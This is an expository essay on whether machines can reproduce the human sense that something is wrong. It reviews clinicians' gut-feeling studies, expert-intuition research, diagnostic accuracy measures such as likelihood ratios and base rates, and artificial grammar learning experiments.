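# Can machines reproduce human intuition? The sense that something is wrong and its computational counterparts

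## The feeling that something is wrong and what reproducing it would mean

Intuition is a judgment that comes quickly and without steps the person can report. In 2004, a family doctor in Flanders made such a judgment about a five-year-old who had been ill for a day. The child was drowsy, vomiting and did not laugh, but had a normal temperature of 36.9 °C. The doctor's working diagnosis was a stomach virus with a cold. The doctor did not refer the child to hospital, but recorded a feeling that something was wrong. The child later went into hospital with bacterial lymphangitis, an infection of the lymph vessels.

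Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, asked doctors for two separate judgments on each child. One was a clinical impression, an overall view of severity that a doctor could in principle justify from the history and examination. The other was a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why. Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, call this second judgment a sense of alarm. It draws on tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot fully state. It is triggered by an anomaly, a case that departs from the normal pattern, whether or not it is harmful. Spotting anomalies is therefore a different task from spotting danger, since many children who look unusual are well and some who are seriously ill look ordinary.

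Engineers build systems for work that sounds similar. These systems learn from many examples, then flag inputs that fit the examples poorly or for which the system's own answer is doubtful. Whether this matches what the Flemish doctor did depends on what the feeling that something is wrong consists of, and on how much of it a machine would have to reproduce.

### The parts of an alarm

An alarm has at least four parts that researchers can study separately: learned expectations, the detection of a mismatch, a felt signal, and the decision to look closer.

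The 28 Dutch family doctors in Stolper and colleagues' focus groups described their expectations as a picture, based on what they knew of the illness or the person. They checked whether the patient in front of them fitted it. Expectations also let people notice what is missing. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004), which draws on a collection of more than 1,000 incidents from interviews with nurses, firefighters, naval officers and others, describes an American commander in the 1991 Gulf War who received a report of a missile heading roughly his way. He knew how much radio traffic a real missile would cause, and noticed that no other ship nearby was sending messages about one. He kept up his defences but turned his main attention elsewhere, and there turned out to be no missile.

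Researchers disagree about how people detect the mismatch. The management researcher David Cowan proposed in 1986 that small discrepancies accumulate until they cross a threshold. Klein and colleagues accept that this sometimes happens, but think it misses the hard cases. In one case they describe, an experienced nurse walked past a newborn, saw that its colour was off and its skin mottled, and stopped to look. The trainee in charge had noticed the baby's temperature falling, thought it was getting cold, and turned up the heat in the incubator. The experienced nurse considered the temperature together with the skin, the rounded belly and a heel prick that was still bleeding, and concluded that the baby was getting sick. On Klein's view, recognising that a reading is a discrepancy is harder than adding discrepancies up. A machine that gives each case a single score for its distance from normal,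 and alerts above a cutoff, seems closer to Cowan's account. The evidence for Klein's account is tentative, though. The incidents are recollections, the researchers deliberately looked for difficult ones, and they treat them as a source of hypotheses.

The nurse was alarmed before she had a diagnosis, and some people feel this early alarm in the body. Doctors in the Dutch groups mentioned the gut, a quickening heartbeat and a tingling spine. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) places such states among feelings that concern a person's own mental processes, like the feeling of having a word on the tip of the tongue. Its theory assumes that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the error to correct itself. Changes in the internal organs then serve as cues to how fast that error is likely to shrink, and the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant accordingly. This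 is a proposal, but one experiment the paper reviews suggests that the felt signal can change when the evidence does not. When researchers sent a vibration too faint to notice through the seats of people taking a memory test, those people more often called an item familiar, whether or not it was.

The last step is the decision to look closer. Another nurse in Klein and colleagues' collection was caring for a pale, shaking, sweating newborn whose test strip put the blood sugar between 45 and 90, above the critical level of 45. She distrusted the strip, repeated it several times, then asked a passing laboratory worker for a proper test, which gave 25. The Flemish doctor had the feeling too but did not refer the child. How often people feel alarm is therefore a separate measurement from how often they act on it. A machine could supply the signal and leave the action to someone else.

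### Four things "reproduced" could mean

A claim that a machine reproduces the sense of alarm could be any of these:

1. Same verdicts: the machine flags the cases that the person flags and passes the rest.
2. Same signal: some number in the machine rises and falls from case to case as the person's unease does.
3. Same mechanism: the machine arrives at its signal in the way the person does.
4. Same experience: the machine feels uneasy, as the person does.

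To test whether machines reach the same verdicts as people, researchers give both the same cases and compare their errors, because two judges can each be right 96% of the time and go wrong on entirely different cases. If their errors are independent, two such judges will agree on about 92% of cases by chance (0.96 × 0.96 for both right, plus 0.04 × 0.04 for both wrong). The usual measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its maximum possible value, so 0 means chance and 1 means the judges err on exactly the same cases. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) applies this measure to vision models and also counts how often a model gives the same answer as people, right or wrong.

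In a test of mental rotation, a model matched people's accuracy but agreed little with them on which trials it got wrong. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports that the model and one group of people each got 96.18% of 550 trials right. The model's error consistency was 0.01 with that group and 0.08 with a second group, while the two human groups scored 0.163 with each other. But 96% accuracy on 550 trials leaves only about 21 mistakes to compare, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that when there are few trials, a handful of them can change the score considerably. The human groups also agreed only weakly with each other, which limits how much agreement anyone could expect from the model.

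A signal carries more information than a verdict because it also ranks the cases that nobody flags. To compare signals, researchers need a linking hypothesis, a stated rule for which machine quantity should track which human one. A common choice for language models is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text. In base 2, a word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 and a word with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3, so under this hypothesis people should take longer to read the second word. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports successes for this link, but also that models differ substantially in their estimates and that larger models do not necessarily predict human reading times better.

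They add that a good overall fit can hide failure on the contrast that matters. If a machine's score and a doctor's unease both rise with a child's fever, the two will correlate even when the score reflects nothing else about the child. Comparing pairs of children with the same temperature, one drowsy and one lively, would be a much harder test.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same step-by-step procedure built from the same basic operations. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the Turing test checks only for weak equivalence. They illustrate the difference with Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments.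 Centaur predicts what people will choose in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. Yet when researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, it often still matched people's choices, which suggests that it was not using what the instructions meant.

Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from tests of this sort, from examining the system's internals, and from removing parts to see whether the human-like pattern disappears. How close the match must be is partly a matter of choice. Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for comparing brains with computers and propose a looser one, a match on seven features of how a solver works. One feature is engagement with uncertainty, which covers tolerating not knowing and not settling too early on a confident answer. They judge that current machines show the outward signs of this engagement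 without actually engaging, though someone who rejects the seven features need not accept that judgment.

Experience is the hardest to get evidence on. Fernández Velasco and Loev use the standard distinction between what a state is like for the person who has it and what that person can report, and they hold that a feeling can affect experience without being available for report. In people, researchers can at least look for bodily signs. For example, word triples with a hidden link, such as "salt, deep, foam" for sea, increase activity in a muscle used for smiling. There is no agreed counterpart in machines, and a language model's description of its own unease is weak evidence because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Some philosophers deny that a machine could have intuition in any sense, and if they are right, the question can be settled without measurement.

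The senses of "reproducing" the feeling are not independent. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, builds on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and its physical form. Two systems that are the same at one level are also the same at the levels above it, but different procedures can compute the same thing. So a machine with the doctor's mechanism, given the same information, would also produce the doctor's signals and verdicts, but a machine that matches the doctor's verdicts may use a different mechanism. Nobody has settled whether experience depends on the procedure or on the physical material that runs it, so we don't know whether a machine with the same procedure would also have the experience.

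### When an intuition deserves trust

Reproducing a person's sense that something is wrong is worthwhile only if that sense is reliable. The most cited account of when it is reliable is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who chose well without comparing options. The paper adopts Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory, and the person need not know what the cue was.

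The environment must therefore contain stable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, but a share price gives no usable signs of where it will go, because traders would already have acted on them. The cues need not be certain. Poker meets the conditions because good play is profitable over many hands, even though any one hand can lose. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands in between, so his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

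These conditions can be hard to check. Kahneman and Klein concede that it was not obvious that experts would do no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasting until a study of many years showed it. Skill also varies within a profession, so an auditor may be good with accounts receivable but poor at sensing fraud. Kahneman and Klein count medicine among the fairly regular environments. A family doctor's feedback looks weaker, though, because only about one child in 200 seen in primary care has a serious, easily missed illness, and the doctor may never hear what happened to a child sent home. The evidence on these doctors' intuition is mixed. Their sense of alarm was associated with serious infection in Flanders, but *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, which covers 8,394 children in England, found that it did not predict a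 return visit after adjustment for other factors.

The person having the intuition cannot tell from the inside whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein found that felt confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because it often reflects how consistent the available information is, and thin, repetitive information can be very consistent. In their simplest example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten comes to mind at once, and about half the students at the most selective American universities gave that answer, as did up to 90% elsewhere. Experts can be good at noticing that a situation breaks a familiar pattern, as a sense of alarm requires, and still be bad at noticing which of their own hunches to doubt, so they may not know how much weight to give the alarm.

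### Measures of accuracy

Confidence cannot establish whether a judgment is accurate, so it has to be checked against outside records. Studies of people and machines share a few measures for doing this. Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that a judge flags. If ten children are seriously ill and the doctor is alarmed about nine, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of good cases that the judge leaves alone. If 100 children are well and the doctor is calm about 80, specificity is 80%. Neither figure is the chance that a given alarm is right. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, compares confusing them to reasoning that because a dog probably has four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog.

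That chance depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases seen that are bad. If 50 children in 1,000 are seriously ill, the base rate is 5%. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the example of a test with the sensitivity and specificity just given. At a base rate of 5%, the test flags 45 of the 50 ill people and 190 of the 950 well ones, so only 19% of its alarms are right. At a base rate of 50%, 82% are right.

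Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A doctor who gives each of ten children a 30% chance of serious illness is well calibrated on them if three turn out to have it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector ranks cases. It is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If two ill children score 0.9 and 0.4 and two well children score 0.5 and 0.1, the ill child scores higher in three of the four possible ill-well pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

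A detector can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model would then advise against major surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. Some researchers call AUROC misleading when bad cases are rare, because it does not show how many false alarms come with each true one. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC measures only ranking, and that no value of it makes a detector useful.

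Usefulness depends on the threshold for acting, which in turn depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the ovarian model, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. A second look at a drowsy child is far less of a burden than an operation, so a doctor or a machine that can ask for one has reason to act on a much weaker signal.

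## Experts at work: what they notice and how often they are right

Most of what researchers know about the cues behind experts' sense of alarm comes from interviews in which experts recall particular incidents. These interviews can reveal cues that no textbook lists, but they can't show how often the alarms are right. Measuring that requires a record of every case the expert saw, including those that raised no alarm. In the studies of ordinary medical practice that kept such a record, most alarms were false.

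### Cues that came out under questioning

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. Klein's group later named this kind of interview the critical decision method. The commander first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline with him, asked what he had seen and known at each moment, and looked for points where he could have acted differently. Commanders rarely remembered having had a choice, so the interviewers sometimes had to ask what a foolish novice might have done. They also asked first whether the commander had deliberately compared options, and turned to other explanations only when he could not describe doing so.

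A commander led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it. The water did not have the effect he expected. He backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The commander credited a sixth sense. The researchers inferred that he had reacted because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do.

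Alarms like this were rare in the interviews. The researchers attributed 127 of the 156 decision points to comparison with a familiar type of situation, and the situation matched in all but three of these. Most of what they documented is therefore intuition about what to do next, rather than a sense that something is wrong.

The questioning also made vague advice specific. A rule to get out when the roof is about to collapse doesn't help someone who cannot tell when that is. In another incident, a commander thought his water was reaching the seat of the fire and waited for white smoke, which shows that a fire is going out. When he had seen none after about 30 seconds, he began to worry that he did not know where the fire was. His worry depended on knowing roughly how long the smoke should take to appear.

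Kahneman and Klein recount a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in newborn intensive care who could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. When the researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses named many cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the cues with nurses at a different hospital and built a training course on them.

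Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method with 19 nurses at three hospitals. The study covered necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs include a swelling belly, traces of blood in the stool, and changes in colour and activity. Any baby is likely to show each of these at some point during its stay, and textbooks listed them without separating early signs from late ones.

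The nurses considered the signs together and checked the baby's chart for a harmless explanation of each. One or two early bowel signs made them watchful. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually made them call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discoloured belly made them call at once. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with one to three years in the unit, and suggests that two years may be enough to learn the pattern.

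Family doctors' cues often depended on knowing the patient. Van den Bruel, Bruyninckx and colleagues (2005), in *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection*, interviewed the parents and doctors of 18 Flemish children in hospital with serious infections. One doctor thought it odd that a two-year-old let herself be examined so easily. Another noticed that a mother who was normally calm about fevers had rung back within hours. None of the children with pneumonia had the chest sounds that textbooks describe. The Dutch doctors in Stolper and colleagues' focus groups also relied on knowing the patient, but said that emotions could interfere. One said that the feeling stopped working when they were angry at a patient.

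Computer experts describe something similar. For *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* (2020), Rick Wash interviewed 21 computing professionals about fraudulent messages they had spotted in their own inboxes. They began by reading the message as a normal one and trying to relate it to the rest of their lives. As they noticed more small things that seemed off, they wanted another explanation, but fraud came to mind only when something prompted it, usually a link they were asked to act on. They then became suspicious and looked for technical proof. This is closer to Cowan's idea of small discrepancies piling up than to Klein's nurse, who saw a sick baby as she walked past, though the discrepancies alone did not make the professionals suspect fraud.

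In March 2024 the software engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor, a hidden way in for attackers, in xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. He was running speed tests and noticed that remote logins were using more processor time than they should, even when they failed. A login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered some odd error messages from a testing tool a few weeks earlier. He traced the delay to code in xz, planted by a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Freund could tell from the delay only that something was unusual, and he had to investigate to learn that it was an attack.

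### Why these reports give no accuracy rate

All of these accounts start from a known outcome. Wash asked people about fraudulent emails they had caught, and they could hardly have described the ones they never noticed. Engineers investigate many small delays that turn out to be harmless and do not become news. Klein and his colleagues wrote that they were studying how commanders decide, not whether their decisions were correct.

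The 18 Flemish children were all seriously ill, so the interviews could not show how many well children are also drowsy or cry strangely. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) included a comparison group: of the 162 feverish children studied at a hospital emergency department in Riga, 46 had a serious bacterial infection and the rest did not. The researchers asked parents about drowsiness, inconsolable crying, moaning, refusing favourite toys and other changes. None of these was significantly associated with serious infection. Changes that seem striking in a child known to be gravely ill may be nearly as common in feverish children who are not.

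Militello's interviews went further than most to avoid this problem. Each nurse described a hunch that had proved right, and the interviewer then asked for one that had proved wrong and for a case in which the nurse had missed the early signs. Because the interviewer asked for one example of each, the interviews include failures but can't show how often each nurse was right.

Memory is also selective. One of the Dutch doctors recalled a man with tightness in the chest that exertion did not bring on. The man seemed well, and the doctor could not say what was wrong but did not trust the situation. It was a heart attack. The doctor remembered thinking "Yes, I was right!" and no longer minded if the next four patients referred turned out to be healthy. Being right once in five referrals could be perfectly acceptable for suspected heart attacks, but someone who hears only this story cannot tell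 whether the doctor was right once in five times or every time.

### Six seriously ill children among 3,369

Van den Bruel and colleagues' 2012 study, which opened this account with the drowsy five-year-old, avoids these problems. Doctors recorded their gut feeling at the end of every consultation, before any test results, and the researchers later checked hospital records. The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be severely ill. Six of these went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of the six, and with 44 of the other 3,363. From these counts:

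- Sensitivity is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.
- Specificity is (3,363 − 44) ÷ 3,363, or 98.7%.
- The share of alarms that were right is 2 ÷ (2 + 44), or about 4%.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an alarm is among ill patients than among well ones. Here it is 33.3% divided by 1.31%, or about 25. This is a strong signal, but 96% of the alarms were false because serious infection was so rare. Six children had one and 3,363 did not, so the odds before considering the doctor's feeling were about 1 to 560. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which raises them to about 1 to 22. A child's risk therefore rose from about one in 560 to one in 23, a large increase, though the child was still probably fine. When the doctor had no such feeling, the risk fell only slightly, to about one in 830.

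These figures rest on only six children. Sensitivity would have been 50% if the doctors had been alarmed about one more of them, and 17% if they had been alarmed about one fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, so the data support a real association but leave its size very uncertain. The researchers also counted doctors who were unsure whether they had a gut feeling as having one. Doctors referred children more often when they had the feeling, which could have led to more tests and more diagnoses. Van den Bruel and colleagues think this did not matter much, because the feeling had similar value among children whom doctors had first judged to be mildly ill.

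Across the whole study, 21 children went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had not referred nine of them at the first visit, although in four of those nine cases the doctor had felt that something was wrong.

In the same study, the odds that a doctor had a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones, after adjustment for the other signs. A history of convulsions had a larger but very uncertain estimated effect, and a high temperature had none. So part of what the doctors reported as their own intuition may have come from a parent who knew the child better. The researchers may have strengthened this link by telling the doctors that the feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother. Together, the factors they recorded explained only about a third of the variation in whether doctors had the feeling.

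Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that doctors respond to an alarm that is right one time in 23 by examining the child fully, seeking advice from someone more experienced, and telling the parents carefully when to come back. They warn that if inexperienced doctors sent every child who raised this alarm to hospital, emergency departments could receive large numbers of unnecessary visits.

### Weaker results elsewhere

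Other studies found a much weaker signal. In the English cohort of children with coughs and respiratory infections, clinicians reported a gut feeling about 1,706 of 8,377 children, or 20%. Within 30 days, 78 of the children went into hospital with a respiratory infection. Clinicians had reported a gut feeling about 30 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 38%, a specificity of 80% and a likelihood ratio of 1.9.

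Even this modest association disappeared when the researchers took other signs into account. The odds of admission were 2.5 times higher with a gut feeling than without one, but only 1.1 times higher after adjustment, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.89. Most of the drop came from adjusting for two signs, wheeze and recession (the drawing-in of the chest as a child struggles to breathe). A statistical model using only the clinician's years since qualification and 13 symptoms and signs could predict which children would prompt a gut feeling with an AUROC of 0.82. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* suggests that clinicians may have been using the feeling as an unconscious marker of such signs. If so, the feeling could be accurate and still add little to a record that already included wheeze and recession.

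The English result may also understate the feeling's value, though probably not by much. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and to 26% of the rest. If the drugs kept some children out of hospital, correct gut feelings would have been counted as false alarms. However, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* cites two other studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions.

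A more important difference is what counted as a "feeling". The English clinicians had a gut feeling about roughly one child in five and tied it closely to obvious signs such as crackles in the chest. The Flemish figures concern children whom the doctor had already judged to be mildly ill, and doctors had the feeling about one in 73 of them. When the English researchers applied a similar restriction, looking at the 3% of children with a gut feeling and a low severity score, they still found no association with admission. But admission is not the same as serious infection, since the English children's discharge diagnoses included croup and viral wheeze, which would not have counted as serious infections in Flanders.

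In Riga, doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children with serious bacterial infections and 19 of the 116 without. Gut feeling therefore had a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 84% and a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Urbane and colleagues describe this predictive value as not significant, which is puzzling because their confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.1 excludes 1, the value at which a gut feeling would not change the probability of infection. The association looks real but weak. These gut feelings may also not be intuition in the Flemish study's sense, because in 21 of the 23 correct cases the doctor had also ticked at least one recognised warning sign, such as shortness of breath or a rash that does not fade under pressure.

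The opposite feeling, that a child's illness was harmless, did better in Riga. Doctors felt sure of this for 46 of the children and were right about 44. Parents' concern, so important in Flanders, was of little use in Riga, where 83% of the parents of seriously infected children thought this illness was different, compared with 59% of the other parents. Most parents who come to a hospital emergency department are already worried, so their worry does little to distinguish the seriously ill children from the rest.

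*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest count for adults. In Spain, 155 family doctors filled in a questionnaire about their gut feelings after seeing 1,487 patients with new complaints. They felt alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. Within two months, 64 of the 1,385 patients the researchers could follow had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of these 64 patients (sensitivity) and no alarm about 79% of the others (specificity), and 12% of their alarms were right.

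In Spain, unlike in England, doctors' alarm was still linked to serious disease after adjustment. The odds were about five times higher when the doctor felt alarm, after accounting for the patient's age and sex, the type and length of the visit, and whether the patient had a symptom associated with cancer. These adjustments were much cruder than the English ones, so the feeling may again have reflected signs that nobody wrote down. Doctors also ordered more tests after feeling alarm, and more testing finds more disease. Over six months, 62% of these patients had laboratory tests, against 41% of those whose doctors had felt reassured. Unexpectedly, doctors who enjoyed analytical thinking felt alarm more often, which does not fit the idea that intuition is the alternative to analysis.

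| Patients | Share with the bad outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, children judged not severely ill | 0.2% | 33% | 98.7% | 25.5 | 4% |
| England, children with respiratory infections | 0.9% | 38% | 80% | 1.9 | 2% |
| Spain, adults with a new complaint | 4.6% | 59% | 79% | 2.8 | 12% |
| Riga, feverish children in hospital | 28% | 50% | 84% | 3.1 | 55% |

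The last column of the table is a poor guide to who has the better intuition. More than half of the alarms in Riga were right, against one in 23 in Flanders, although the Flemish alarms had a likelihood ratio eight times as high. If the Riga doctors saw the Flemish children and kept their likelihood ratio, about one in 185 of their alarms would be right. If the Flemish doctors worked in the Riga hospital and kept theirs, about nine in ten would be right. These figures illustrate the effect of the base rate and are not forecasts, because a likelihood ratio can change with the setting.

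Other studies that Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues cite found figures similar to Spain's or somewhat higher. In Denmark, just under 10% of family doctors' suspicions of cancer or other serious disease were right. In a Dutch study of gut feelings about cancer, 35% were right. In France, among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, a sense of alarm raised the probability of a life-threatening disease from 20% to 35%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. A sense of reassurance lowered the probability to 12%.

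Dinant, Buntinx and Butler (2007), in *The necessary shift from diagnostic to prognostic research*, describe an earlier pair of studies on chest pain. They report that among 320 patients in general practice, doctors' gut feelings successfully predicted serious heart or lung disease in 82% of cases. Without the number of false alarms, that figure cannot be compared with the others. When researchers repeated the study in the emergency department of a large university hospital, gut feelings distinguished serious from harmless cases much less well. Dinant and colleagues offer two possible reasons, but do not know whether either is right: every hospital patient had technological tests straight away, and the doctors who saw them first were young residents.

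Denmark and the UK already accept a family doctor's sense of alarm as a reason to refer a patient for cancer tests. Carter, Roland and colleagues (2020) reviewed the factors that affect when children with serious infections are admitted to hospital. In *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family*, they call for better training and a mandate to attend to gut feeling. The 12 studies they reviewed include the Flemish and Riga ones, so their recommendation adds no separate evidence of accuracy. It makes sense if attending to a feeling means taking a second look, but the counts would not support treating the feeling as a diagnosis.

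### Where suspicion fails

People also have strong intuitions about whether someone is lying, but these are only slightly more accurate than guessing. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined results from more than 24,000 people who had judged whether others were telling the truth, without special equipment or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 47% of the lies (the sensitivity) and 61% of the truths (the specificity), which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for a judgment that someone is lying. People whose jobs involve detecting lies, such as police officers, did no better than others. Most of the lies in these experiments had low stakes, so a practised detective questioning a suspect about a crime could conceivably do better.

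The United States has tried to use such suspicions at airports. From 2007 the Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and picked some out for extra screening. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2010 that officers had singled out about 152,000 passengers between 2004 and 2008. Police arrested about 1,100 of them, for reasons such as immigration offences and outstanding warrants, and officials did not know of any arrest for terrorism. In 2013 the auditors found that officers' referral rates varied widely, and advised Congress to limit the programme's funding. In 2017 they found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 behaviours officers then looked for.

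Attackers are so rare that even a good screener's alarms would almost all have been false. If one passenger in a million were planning an attack, and officers matched the Flemish doctors' likelihood ratio of 25, about one alarm in 39,000 would be right. Officers also could not learn much from such work, because almost every passenger is harmless whether or not the officer feels suspicious.

### How much feedback explains

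Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, stable cues and practice with clear feedback, seem to explain these failures. The outward signs of lying are faint and inconsistent, and people seldom find out whether a stranger lied to them. Lie detection meets neither condition, so we cannot tell from it which one matters more.

Kahneman's own early career is a better test. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. The training school sent back statistics showing that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value. This feedback did not make the judgments accurate, presumably because the interviews and field tests contained little that could predict success, and it did not weaken his conviction about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 1992 review by the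 psychologist James Shanteau, which found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors. Shanteau listed predictable outcomes and good feedback among the differences between the two groups, along with others, such as whether the thing being judged stays the same. Physicians and nurses appeared in both groups, depending on the task.

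There is little evidence that doctors' alarms become more accurate with years of practice, as they should if feedback sharpens them. In Flanders, the odds of having a gut feeling apart from the clinical assessment fell by about 5% with each year of experience, and senior doctors' feelings were no more accurate than junior doctors'. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors come to recognise the triggers consciously, so the feeling becomes part of the ordinary assessment. In England, more experienced clinicians had the feeling more often but were no more accurate. In Riga, the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for residents, but the confidence intervals overlap. The main exception is the Dutch cancer study, in which older doctors' alarms were right more often.

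Years in practice are a crude measure of feedback, however, since family doctors may never learn what happened to the children they sent home. Comparing workplaces should help, because hospital doctors often get test results within hours. If feedback improves intuition, their sense that something is wrong should be more accurate than family doctors'. But the chest pain studies found the reverse, and the Riga doctors did no better than the Spanish family doctors. This is only weak evidence against the value of feedback, because the patients differ so much. By the time someone reaches a hospital, a parent or another doctor has often already acted on the most telling signs, so the patients who arrive there are harder to tell apart.

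Fire commanders and neonatal nurses probably get the best feedback of anyone described here, since a floor collapses within minutes and a blood test comes back within days. If feedback matters as much as Kahneman and Klein think, their sense that something is wrong should be right more often than a family doctor's. The interviews with commanders and nurses include no count of false alarms, so they can't be used to confirm this.

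## Laboratory experiments on learning without stated rules

Nurses and fire commanders learn their cues over years, in places where nobody records every case. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing simple tasks with unstated rules. They know exactly what there is to learn, can count every judgment, and can question participants straight afterwards. Participants have little at stake, so psychologists learn more from these experiments about how people detect a mismatch than about how alarm feels. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether participants know more than they can say.

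### Letter strings with hidden rules

The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the best-known method in 1967. He made strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a network of points connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. The letters along any route from the start to an exit form a grammatical string. Some arrows loop back, so a letter can repeat. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) gives MVT, VXM, MTTTVT and VXVRXR as strings from one such grammar.

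Reber first had participants memorise a set of grammatical strings, which they thought was a memory test. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort 44 new strings by whether they followed the same rules. They got 79% right, where guessing would give 50%, but could not state the rules. In the usual version, as Karpicke and Pisoni (2004) describe it, half of the test strings are grammatical and participants get no feedback on their answers, so they can't learn the rules during the test. Other researchers have repeated the result many times, though accuracy is more often around 65%.

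In a 1978 study, Reber and Allen asked people to justify each judgment as they made it. Shanks and St. John report that people gave a reason for only 821 of 2,000 judgments. The most common reasons concerned pairs of letters, especially the pair at the start of a string. Accuracy was 81.2% after one kind of training and 72.4% after another. If each kind supplied half of the judgments, about 1,536 were correct. Even if every judgment with a reason was correct, that leaves 715 correct among the 1,179 without one, or 61%. So people did better than guessing even when they gave no reason. That fits the definition of intuition used here, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was unconscious, because people may have had reasons that seemed too vague to mention.

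### What the learners knew

Reber thought that people had learned the rules of the grammar without being aware of it. Shanks and St. John objected that researchers had not tested awareness properly, and proposed two requirements for such tests. Under their information criterion, the questions must concern whatever people used to make their judgments. Someone who has noticed that VX is common and XT never occurs will fail a question about the rules, but can still reject many bad strings. Under their sensitivity criterion, the test of awareness must be at least as good at drawing out conscious knowledge as the task itself. Free description is a poor test by this standard, because people regularly recognise things they fail to recall.

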